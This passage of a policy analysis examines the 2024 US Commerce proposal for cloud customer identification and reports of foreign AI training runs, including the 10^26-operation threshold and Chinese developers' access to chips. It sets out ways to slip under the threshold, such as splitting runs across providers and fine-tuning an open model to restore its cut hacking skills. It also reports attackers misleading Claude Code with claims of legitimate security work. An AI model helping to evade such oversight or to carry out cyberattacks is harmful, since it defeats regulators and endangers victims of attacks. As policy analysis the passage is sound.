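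Commerce gave no separate cost estimate for section 7.308. It combined the training reports with the paperwork from foreign resellers, and assumed that about half of all providers would have such work because about half have a foreign reseller. The calculation does not use the number of foreign customers who train large models. Commerce said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, and its discussion of them deals with cyberattacks and does not mention AI training.

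The coalition called the estimates far too low. It found more than 17,000 businesses in a census category that it considered a better match for cloud providers, and one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks. It also cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, compared with about $39 in Commerce's figures, though banks have stricter duties than the proposed rule would impose on cloud companies. These criticisms concern identity checks, so they don't help much in estimating the cost of training reports, which only a handful of providers might ever have to file.

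The same IEEPA penalties apply to both halves of the rule. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 for each violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. The fixed amount sets the maximum for a server that costs $24 a month, but the transaction value would set it for a large training run. If a customer rented 25,000 chips for 10^7 seconds at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract would be worth about $139 million and the maximum penalty for failing to report it would be about $278 million.

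A person or company that wilfully broke the rules could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual could face up to 20 years in prison. Commerce expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties more often than criminal ones. But a provider could be liable for missing a training run it should have known about, which makes the lack of guidance on what to look for more serious.

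### The response

Commerce received 522 comments, compared with 21 in its 2021 consultation. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), some commenters proposed other definitions of a large AI model, some warned that honest developers would move to foreign cloud providers, and others wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements. In *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. But it asked Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures in section 7.308 or limit them to companies not covered by the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that restricts what providers may give the government.

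Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University, separated the two halves of the rule most clearly in *CSET IaaS KYC RFI Response*. They recommended that Commerce go ahead with customer identification but delay the AI reports until allied countries had agreed to similar ones. Otherwise, they argued, foreign developers could avoid the reports by using foreign providers, and allies might resent the American government collecting information about their companies' models.

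Feldgoise and Dohmen also objected that Commerce had explained how hackers abuse rented servers but not why it wanted to monitor training. The harm a model does depends largely on how people use it, which becomes known only after training. They noted that criminals had already used Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, for malicious cyber activity. If an attacker rented an American server only to run such a model, the provider would have no training run to report, though it would still have to check who the customer was.

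## Which training runs would the threshold have caught?

Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule each had a test for which models it covered. No cloud provider ever filed a report under either test, because President Trump revoked the order before Commerce finished the rule. But foreign developers have since trained models that are good at hacking, and we can work out roughly whether the tests would have covered them. The order's test would probably have missed Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026.

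### The two tests

To meet Biden's interim condition, as printed in the Federal Register, a model had to both require more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster of machines in a single data centre. The cluster had to be linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order, which covered reports by AI developers and by companies with large clusters, used the same figures as separate conditions. A model above 10^26 operations counted wherever it was trained, and a large cluster counted whatever it was running. The order gives no reason for requiring both conditions for cloud providers. The drafters may have wanted to give providers an easy first check, since a provider knows how big its clusters are and could ignore the duty if none was big enough.

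The proposed rule has no such figures. The Department of Commerce defined a covered model as one with "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". The model must also have capabilities that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity.

The technical half is ambiguous. In Order 14110, a dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many contexts and learns from broad data, generally without human labels. If Commerce meant these features, the threshold was low. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than one-fiftieth of 10^26. But Commerce may have meant the conditions in section 4.2(b) under which developers must report, in which case the threshold for most models would have been 10^26 operations.

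The capability part of the threshold would have been hard to apply because reports would often have been due before training began. The provider would then have had to guess the model's hacking ability from its size, data and purpose.

Commerce planned to settle these questions later in "interpretive rules" that set technical conditions. It gave one example of a possible condition, a threshold for the computing used in pre-training. In this first stage, a model learns from a very large body of general data. Developers then improve the model in later stages, called post-training.

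Commerce appears never to have issued any of these interpretive rules. It had no final definition to interpret, and the order that instructed it to set the conditions was revoked in January 2025.

If Commerce had finalized the rule without setting technical conditions, the order's interim condition would have supplied a numerical threshold, because a model that met it "shall be considered" to have the relevant capabilities. Providers would then have known that the rule covered the very largest models, but not whether it exempted smaller ones, since the draft definition contains no minimum.

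### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and that training uses 40% of this on average because chips spend time waiting for data. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million to $210 million. Using more chips makes the run shorter but not cheaper.

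The cluster condition depends on peak capacity, so the smallest qualifying cluster has 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips. It finishes the run in about 29 days. A cluster half that size takes 58 days, costs the same, and falls outside the interim condition.

| Chips in one data centre | Peak operations a second | Days to reach 10^26 | Cost | Meets the interim condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 | $140–210 million | Yes |
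| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 58 | $140–210 million | No |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 116 | $140–210 million | No |

A cluster just under the limit performs about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so for a three-month run the real threshold was about three times the 10^26 in the order. Two clusters of 50,000 chips in different data centres would also escape the threshold, even if they trained one model together in 29 days.

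The 29-day figure depends on how much of the chips' peak speed the developer uses. At 30%, the smallest qualifying cluster takes about 39 days, and at 50% it takes about 23. Faster chips do not change these figures, because a cluster needs fewer of them to reach 10^20 operations per second.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about which customers it covers. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits, and the order counts every operation equally, so a cluster of 50,000 chips could qualify if Commerce used the faster rate. It is also unclear whether "cluster" means the machines a customer rents or all the machines connected to them. If it means all of them, a customer renting half of a 100,000-chip cluster would be covered, but one renting all of a smaller cluster would not.

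A size threshold would make no sense for the servers that attackers rent, because the harm depends on what the attacker does with the machine. RedVDS rented out virtual computers for $24 a month. If one performed 10^11 operations a second, it would need about 32 million years to reach 10^26 operations, but it could start sending phishing messages within an hour. Any useful minimum would exempt the cheap servers that Order 13984 was written for. Reports on AI training do need a minimum, because without one a provider would have to consider reporting every foreign student who trained a small model for a course.

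### Which models are above the line?

Leading AI companies seldom publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database estimating the number of operations used to train each model. To study spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it converted these estimates into dollars. It then compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for computing months before a release. Any list of released models is therefore a few months behind the training runs. Reports from cloud providers would have informed the government earlier, which is one of the better arguments for them.

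The training runs that most clearly exceed 10^26 operations are American. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, probably took several times that many to train. The strongest American models of 2026 very likely exceed the threshold too, since a run of 10^26 operations costs at most about $210 million at these prices and their developers spend billions. But section 7.308 covers training by or for foreign persons, so an American company training its own model would not appear in the reports.

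Among foreign developers, Moonshot has published enough for a rough estimate. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, described a model with one trillion parameters that uses only about 32 billion of them at a time. It is a mixture of experts, which means that the model consists partly of many small sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few. The number of operations depends on the active parameters. K2 pre-trained on 15.5 trillion pieces of text, so the estimate is:

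6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is 3% of the threshold, or about $4 million to $6 million of rented computing at the same prices. Putting all one trillion parameters into the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25 operations, which is about 31 times the correct figure and just below the threshold.

In July 2026, Moonshot released K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters at a time as K2, or about 90 billion, and learned from twice as much text, its pre-training took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold in pre-training, K3 would have needed about 186 trillion pieces of text, 12 times as many as K2. These assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two, but they are less likely to be off by the factor of six needed to reach the threshold.

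K3.1 Pro has the same pre-training as K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving K3 more post-training, with substantially more computing for that stage. Moonshot did not say how much. On the assumptions above, post-training would have needed about five times as much computing as pre-training for the total to reach 10^26. K3.1 Pro was therefore probably below the threshold, although this estimate is less certain than the one for K2.

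Kimi K3.1 Pro is nevertheless strong at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of how well the model exploits real software flaws. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, and it compared the model with a version trained with that material included.

| Model | Tasks solved |
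|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

These scores are a problem for any threshold based on computing. K3 and K3.1 Pro would have the same operation count under a limit on pre-training, the one condition that Commerce suggested, yet K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks. The two versions of K3.1 Pro scored almost ten points apart because of what they were trained on, though their training probably took nearly the same number of operations.

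V4.1-Flash, from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, may be an even better example. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that K3.1 Pro costs $12 for a million tokens (pieces of text) in and a million out, while V4.1-Flash costs $0.75 at off-peak times. Price is only a rough guide to a model's size, but a model that sells for one-sixteenth as much probably uses far fewer parameters at a time, and so took fewer operations per token to train. V4.1-Flash still scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

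American policy may have made such models more common. Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and Fortune (2026) quoted Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Such a developer tries to get the most ability out of each operation, so a threshold set for richer companies will tend to miss its training runs.

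Even a much lower threshold would have caught these models only if their developers had rented computing from a US provider or one of its resellers. Commerce also proposed not to count a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider. The rule would not have covered a Chinese company that trained on its own chips in China.

### Training that a threshold misses

Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful choices more likely. For a hacking task, the program might check whether an attack on a test machine worked. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's account of K3, groups reinforcement learning with other computing that developers add after building a large base model. It argues that open-model developers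 progressed quickly in this area for two years, while most of their models stayed at around one trillion parameters.

The computation used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is also hard to count. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. If the model learns from every attempt, producing them accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer discards nine attempts out of ten, the share rises to about three-quarters. Biden and Commerce left open whether producing attempts counts as training. This work also doesn't need fast connections between machines, so a developer could spread it across several data centres or providers while a smaller cluster did the learning.

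In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters learns from one trillion pieces of text written by a much larger model. This takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than one five-hundredth of the threshold, because the count excludes the operations used to train the larger model. Developers disagree about how much of the progress of Chinese open models comes from distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that these models advance just by learning from American ones. Even if he is right about K3, a smaller developer can still use distillation to get some of a large model's ability with a tiny fraction of the operations.

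Fine-tuning, or giving a finished model a little more training for a particular purpose, takes even less computation. Anyone can download the weights of K3.1 Pro from the page titled Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and a customer could try to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot held back. Training the model's 90 billion active parameters on one billion tokens of text about cyberattacks would take about 5 × 10^20 operations. The threshold is nearly 200,000 times higher. The training might not recover the whole difference between 81% and 90.5%, but a compute threshold would not detect the attempt.

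Regulators could count the original training as part of the fine-tuned model's total. The order's wording may allow this, since it refers to the computing a model "requires". But then anyone who slightly adjusted a very large open model, for example to answer customers in Portuguese, would have a model above 10^26. The cluster condition would exclude most of these cases, which is probably its most useful effect.

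A developer could also split a run by training a model to 3 × 10^25 operations with one provider, saving the weights, and continuing with the next. After four providers the model would be above the threshold, but none of them would have supplied as much as a third of the total. At two bytes per parameter, a model as large as K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 75 minutes. The extra data needed to resume training might make the transfer a few times longer. Developers already stop and resume training for ordinary reasons. Huxiu noted that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after the model it was built on.

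Splitting a run across distant sites at the same time is harder than splitting it in sequence, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates. Under the rule, splitting a run in sequence does not lower the model's total compute, and a provider that knew the whole plan would have to report it. But each provider would depend on the customer to mention the others.

### A plain number or a flexible definition

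BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked Commerce to replace its definition with a plain compute threshold, and suggested 10^26 operations. It argued that a number would be objective and would match the rest of the AI order. It objected that providers could not tell from the phrase "technical parameters of concern" which parameters were risky, and that Commerce had not shown that the number of parameters measures risk. It also objected that Commerce could set and revise the later conditions without any clear standard.

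BSA admitted that such a threshold would be too broad, because providers cannot tell what a customer is using a large amount of computing for, and too narrow, because it would leave out powerful smaller models. BSA still thought it was the best available way to find the most capable models.

A simple threshold on the amount of computing would have worked better than the interim condition. BSA wanted the duty to apply when a foreign customer gains access to a large, defined amount of computing, and did not require that computing to be in a single data centre. The duty would then have covered both the 50,000-chip and 100,000-chip runs, although BSA wanted the customer to report its training run and the provider only to check that the customer had done so. The drawback is that the duty could also have covered companies that were not training AI. A foreign company that rented 50,000 chips to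 answer its users' questions could pass 10^26 operations within months.

The other fault is serious because the stated purpose of the reports was to find models that could help with cyberattacks, and the threshold misses a model that solves 81% of the tasks in a hacking test. The fault matters less if the government wants to know which foreign companies are training the largest models in the world. For that purpose, 10^26 is a reasonable place to start, and Moonshot itself put K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models at hacking.

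Commerce could have chosen a lower threshold. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered K2, but a run of that size costs only about $1.4 million to $2.1 million at the prices assumed here. Many ordinary companies can afford that, and providers would have had to send those companies' payment details and login records to the government. The lower threshold would still have missed most distillation and fine-tuning.

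The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the flexible definition was too broad, because any AI model could help a criminal with something, even if only by generating phone numbers to dial or rearranging text. A careful provider, it said, would therefore have to report every foreign customer who trained any model. The coalition overstated this a little, because it described only the capability half of the definition. But nobody knew what a "technical parameter of concern" was, so the technical half gave providers little protection.

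Commerce left the missing limits to its interpretive rules, and the coalition considered it unlawful to set them that way without public comment. It cited court decisions under which an agency cannot avoid the comment process by "interpreting" words too vague to have a definite meaning. One of its cases, *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), fits the dispute closely because it concerned the same kind of number as a threshold of 10^26 operations. A regulation required enclosures strong enough for the animals inside, and the department interpreted it to require an eight-foot fence around dangerous animals. The appeals court held that this height did not follow from the regulation and that the department should have asked for comments first.

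Public comment would also have been useful, because providers know more than Commerce about how customers use large clusters. Someone might have pointed out that, because of the word "and" in the interim condition, a customer could avoid it by renting half as many chips for twice as long.

The Department of Commerce had already asked how it should set and update the conditions, and another round of comments would have been slow. The comment period on the proposed rule lasted 91 days, almost as long as the 99 days between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and an agency needs months more to read the comments and publish a final version. But American law lets an agency skip advance comment when it has good cause, such as real urgency. Commerce could have sought comment on its first threshold and saved that exception for a sudden change in what smaller models could do.

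## Does identifying the customer help when the customer is an AI developer?

A compute threshold only determines which training runs a provider must report. Each report would still have included the customer's name, address, payment details and logins, because Commerce took those fields from rules aimed at hackers. Investigators of a cyberattack lack that information, but a provider that rents out thousands of AI chips for several months usually has most of it already.

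### An attacker and a developer

The attacker in the tracing example rents a cheap server and plans to abandon it before anyone investigates. The name on the account may belong to a real customer who knows nothing about the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a robust criminal market in stolen logins for cloud accounts, many of them dormant.

Using 10^26 operations costs a developer $140 million to $210 million at the prices assumed earlier, which is too much to charge to a stolen card. The provider will negotiate a contract and check that the customer can pay. Training the model is normally lawful, and the developer usually announces the finished model under its own name because it wants users and investors.

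BSA argued that Orders 13984 and 14110 needed separate rules because their goals were too different, even though both would make companies collect and report information about customers. In its view, Order 13984 is aimed at the misuse of American cloud services, while Order 14110 was partly about managing their legitimate use to train AI models.

BSA's members include companies that would have to do this work, so it had an interest in splitting the rule. But it didn't oppose identifying AI developers, and said know-your-customer duties could play an important role if confined to the most capable models.

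Several of BSA's smaller complaints support its main argument, although BSA made them for other reasons. For example, it wanted customers to be able to use an account while the provider was still verifying them, since otherwise they might choose a foreign competitor. Early access would greatly help an attacker, who may need a server for only an hour, but it would do little to weaken the government's oversight of a training run that lasts a month.

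BSA also objected to the yearly certification, in which a provider would have to describe its customer bases in foreign countries. BSA pointed out that cyberattacks are carried out by specific people, not by "customer bases." That is a good objection to collecting the information for use against hackers. But a country-by-country description would be useful to an official who wants to know where foreign AI companies rent their computing.

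How long providers keep records also matters less for training runs than for cyber abuse. Commerce proposed two years after an account was closed or last used, and BSA wanted no more than 90 days. The longer period could help investigators of cyber abuse, because victims sometimes discover an intrusion many months after it happens. With a training run, Commerce would already have the report.

The case for a single rule is mostly administrative. A provider that has verified a customer for one purpose can reuse that work for the other, and both duties need the same definitions of a provider and a foreign person. But Commerce could have written separate duties using the same definitions, then finished the identity-check requirements without deciding what a covered model was.

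### Who is behind the contract

The best argument for identifying AI developers is that the company that signs a contract may not be the one that will use the chips. Suppose a new company in Singapore rents 50,000 chips. A holding company owns it, and the money comes from a developer in a third country that does not want to be identified. The provider knows the Singapore company's name and that it pays its bills, but may have no commercial reason to find out more.

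Identity checks could reveal who ultimately owns a customer. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, providers rarely, if ever, ask about beneficial owners. The problem is worse with resellers, which guard their customer lists as valuable commercial assets, so the company that owns the machines may never see a customer's details.

In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) made a broader case for the proposed rule, which they thought would show the government who was developing the most advanced models, where, and on what hardware. They also noted that officials could defend the rule as narrow, since only a handful of foreign companies had the money and skill to train such models. If so, the reports would be few enough to read them all properly.

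A report could also give early warning, often months before the developer released the model. Officials could use that time to ask follow-up questions or prepare for a model that was likely to be good at finding software flaws. The warning would be most useful for a developer that nobody was watching, such as a new company with a rich backer, and less useful for Moonshot, since people already expect it to train another large model.

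Still, the draft's identification requirement is rather weak. A beneficial owner is an individual who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. A developer could lend the Singapore company money, or pay in advance for all its computing, without owning any of it. The definition of a covered transaction is better because it includes training "on behalf of" a foreign person, but the required report has no field for that person if somebody else signs the contract. Commerce could have asked who would receive the finished weights. The answer would usually identify the real customer, though the provider would have to trust the customer to answer honestly.

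### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Recent cases show how often AI developers hide who they are. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but for years those companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in this way. Tom's Hardware, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that a company in Jakarta operates the chips and that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. According to PC Gamer, which drew on the same investigation, the Silicon Valley server manufacturer Aivres sold 32 racks of the chips for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Indosat apparently bought them only after it had lined up INF Tech as a customer.

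So the provider knew who its customer was before it owned the machines. The proposed rule would not have required a report, because Indosat is not a US provider and was renting out its own hardware, not reselling an American cloud service. The cluster was also small. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, as assumed earlier, 2,300 chips have about 2% of the capacity in the interim condition, and even chips ten times as fast would fall well short.

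Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a more complicated case. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that it supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), Singapore business filings show a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba financing Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed.

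The subsidiary is called Apex Enterprise Solutions. An outsider could not tell from that name or from Speedmatrix's that Alibaba was involved, so a good identity check might reveal this kind of connection. But the link is financing, which a check on beneficial owners could easily miss, and it does not show that Alibaba used any of the chips. Reuters found the link in company filings, so a determined provider could probably have found it too.

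Moonshot's case rests on an accusation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the access came through an unnamed party in Thailand, which leaves open whether that party concealed Moonshot's name from anyone.

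Moonshot also looked at data centres in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about clusters for training. Such an enquiry is hard to make anonymously, since the operator will want to know who will pay. AsiaOne reported that some Chinese companies, expecting new American restrictions, contacted data-centre operators in November 2026 about reserving Nvidia chips.

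| Customer | Location of the chips | Was the customer's identity hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | No; the operator apparently had the customer before it had the chips |
| Megaspeed's Chinese customers | Southeast Asia, including Malaysia | Partly; company filings show a financial link to Alibaba that the names do not suggest |
| Moonshot, as alleged | Thailand | Unclear; the party that provided access is unnamed |
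| Companies reserving capacity in November 2026 | Outside China | Apparently not; some contacted operators themselves |

The behaviour of chip sellers also suggests that operators usually know their customers' nationality. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers had refused to supply companies that rent out AI computing if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. Nvidia had earlier refused to sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to such firms. Neither condition makes much sense unless operators can tell which customers are Chinese.

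People hide more when the transaction is illegal. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the prosecutors, that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and a substantial part went to China. The defendants have not been convicted. If the charges are right, the company acted as an intermediary for customers who could not legally buy the servers themselves. INF Tech had less reason to hide because it could legally rent.

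A developer's incentive to conceal itself is probably the best guide to when identification will be useful. A duty to report lawful training creates only a modest incentive, while a ban creates a strong one. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ownership checks matter more under such a rule than under the 2024 proposal, because a Chinese developer now has something to gain from using an intermediary with a non-Chinese name.

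The cases also show that a customer may be well known to its provider but unknown to the US government. Stanciuc wrote that in August 2026 the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security was still compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies used restricted chips remotely. The data centre operators could presumably have named those customers quickly, but they had no duty to tell the US government. The proposed rule would have created that duty only for US providers and their resellers.

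### Would hackers train large models?

Commerce officially justified the rule by pointing to malicious actors rather than lawful developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) describes a risk that foreign malicious actors would use American cloud services in ways that could harm the country, including to train large AI models. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau, said the rule put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". If hackers did train such models on rented American servers, they would have strong reasons to hide their identities, so identity checks would suit the AI reports after all.

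Most criminals can't afford a training run that costs more than $100 million, and someone who rents a disposable server for $24 a month is unlikely to buy one. A criminal group could pay for a much smaller run, perhaps to fine-tune an existing model, but a threshold near 10^26 operations would exclude that run.

A foreign intelligence service might have the money to train a model on rented machines in the United States. But a court order or an American intelligence agency might reach its training data and finished weights there, and it would have to use the machines for weeks without arousing suspicion. Data centres in its own country, or in a friendly or indifferent third country, would be safer if they had enough chips. The main exception is a state that is short of advanced chips and can rent the machines through a respectable company. The cloud provider would then have to find out who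 is behind the contract.

Allison and Triolo accepted the government's premise that the rule would make it harder for hostile states and others to train AI systems for hacking. But they also wrote that an attacker might simply have access to such a system through the cloud. That is a large concession, because an attacker who can use a capable model has little need to train one.

Known attacks fit this second possibility better. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. The attackers used a model that Anthropic had already trained and told it they were doing legitimate security work.

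Ukraine's computer emergency response team described another method in July 2025. Malicious software on a victim's computer sent requests to Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned. The software reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Feldgoise and Dohmen gave a simpler example in 2024, noting that criminals were already using Llama 2. In each of these cases, a cloud provider would have had no large training run by the attackers to report.

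This evidence is much stronger for criminals than for states. An AI company can report only what it sees on its own service, and victims see only the attack, so a government might train a hacking model in secret without either noticing. But secret training is also less necessary now that anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A training run can therefore contribute to an attack without the developer's involvement. For example, a lawful company might train and publish a model that somebody else later downloads and uses to break into a hospital's network. The training report would identify the company, but investigators would have to find the attacker through ordinary server and account records.

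### The other aim: limiting China's access to chips

The hacking premise seems less central to what officials said when they announced the rule. In a Reuters interview carried by NDTV, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the United States was trying as hard as it could to deny China the computing power to train its own models, but asked "what good is that if they go around that to use our cloud". Chips that American companies could not ship to China were already in American data centres, and she wanted to close down "that avenue for potential malicious activity".

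That last phrase is hard to interpret. A Chinese company that trains a chatbot on rented chips is not engaged in malicious activity as the cyber orders use the term. Raimondo may have meant military or intelligence uses of the model, or used the language of the hacking emergency for a policy about chips. Either way, she grouped China with "non-state actors" as users the government did not want on American cloud services.

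At an event the same day, she described the duty more broadly, saying companies would have to tell Commerce whenever a foreign customer trained a large language model on their cloud, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024). She didn't name a country there, but Rozen and Hawkins (2024) wrote in *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate* that the effort would probably focus on Chinese firms, and that Washington could use the requirements to cut off one of those firms' main sources of computing power.

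Allison and Triolo read the proposal as an attempt to solve three problems: hackers' use of American servers, Chinese companies' use of rented chips to get around export controls, and wider dangers from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons. This seems right, and it explains some of the draft's odd features. Each problem calls for different information. To trace a hacker, investigators need a verified identity and a record of logins. To enforce a policy on China, officials need to know who ultimately controls the customer and how many chips it uses. To judge whether a model is dangerous, they need to know what it can do, which the initial report would not have included.

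The reports would have been more useful for China policy than for fighting hackers, because an export-control official mostly wants to know a Chinese developer's name and chips. But they would not have given that official any power to act, because a lawful training run was not grounds for a special measure. Raimondo said that providers should have the burden of knowing which of their biggest customers were training the biggest models. She said that what the government would do with the information "depends on what we find."

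That answer is defensible, because governments often collect information before they know what policy it will support, and in early 2024 nobody could say how capable foreign models would become. The defence is weaker for a duty that covered every foreign country. Allison and Triolo reported that a group of French AI experts had already warned President Emmanuel Macron about privacy and trade secrets, and had worried that the American plans could slow AI development elsewhere. A rule meant for China would have required an American cloud provider to collect the payment details of Mistral, a French AI startup, if Mistral trained a covered model on its service. A narrower rule could have exempted allied countries, but that would have made the rule's second aim explicit.

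### Tracing accounts used for distillation

Account tracing is much better suited to unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but leading AI companies restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is to build a competitor. To collect enough answers, the developer needs accounts with a company such as Anthropic and must send it a very large number of questions. A developer that ignores the terms has good reason to open those accounts in other people's names.

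Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models in the same post about the chips in Thailand. He wrote that the company had a "sophisticated internal platform" for doing so and switched its methods of access to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that the target was Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

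Switching methods of access suggests concealment but does not prove that anyone used false names. Anthropic had made a more specific claim in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If that is accurate, the same company could rent chips under its own name while hiding its identity to use Claude.

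Investigating distillation would resemble tracing a cyberattack. The accounts involved are cheap and easy to replace, and an injured party wants to know who is responsible. Anthropic might notice hundreds of accounts sending similar questions at a steady rate, and find that they shared payment cards or internet addresses. If some of those addresses belonged to servers at an American hosting company, the company's records could connect the servers with a customer, and perhaps with further accounts that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic can also see the questions and answers, so it is in a better position than a hosting company that cannot look inside its customers' machines.

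The proposed rule would have helped with only part of this. Someone who sends questions to Claude is using software that Anthropic chose, so the service is probably not IaaS. BSA read the definition as excluding such ready-made services and asked Commerce to say so explicitly. If so, Anthropic would not have had to verify its users. The hosting company would have had to verify a foreign customer who rented the servers. Commerce also wanted to include proxy services, which distillers could use to disguise where their questions came from.

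Distillation also may not meet the cyber orders' definition of malicious activity. A distiller breaks a contract and perhaps lies about its identity, but it gets the answers through ordinary use of the model. A government lawyer could argue that a false account makes the access unauthorized and that the large-scale copying compromises confidential information. This argument might succeed, but it is much harder to make than in a case involving a stolen password. If it failed, Commerce could not use the special measures against the distiller.

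Even against ordinary hackers, identity checks may not help much. NSTAC concluded in 2023 that requiring providers to verify foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. Experts who briefed the committee expected the most dangerous attackers to use US telephone numbers and internet addresses to pass as Americans, take over other people's servers, or move to uncooperative providers abroad. NSTAC also said that rules aimed only at foreigners would give attackers more reason to look American. Some of the experts thought demand for stolen identities would grow.

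The committee's members came from the industry that would have had to carry out the checks, and its finding is about preventing abuse. Records can help investigators after an attack even if they deter nobody, though company representatives told NSTAC that this benefit was also unproven. The evasion methods the committee described would work just as well for a distiller with thousands of small accounts, but a developer that wanted 100,000 chips would find them much harder to use, because a provider looks more closely at a $140 million contract than at a $24-a-month account.

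## What can a cloud provider know about a training run, and what may it disclose?

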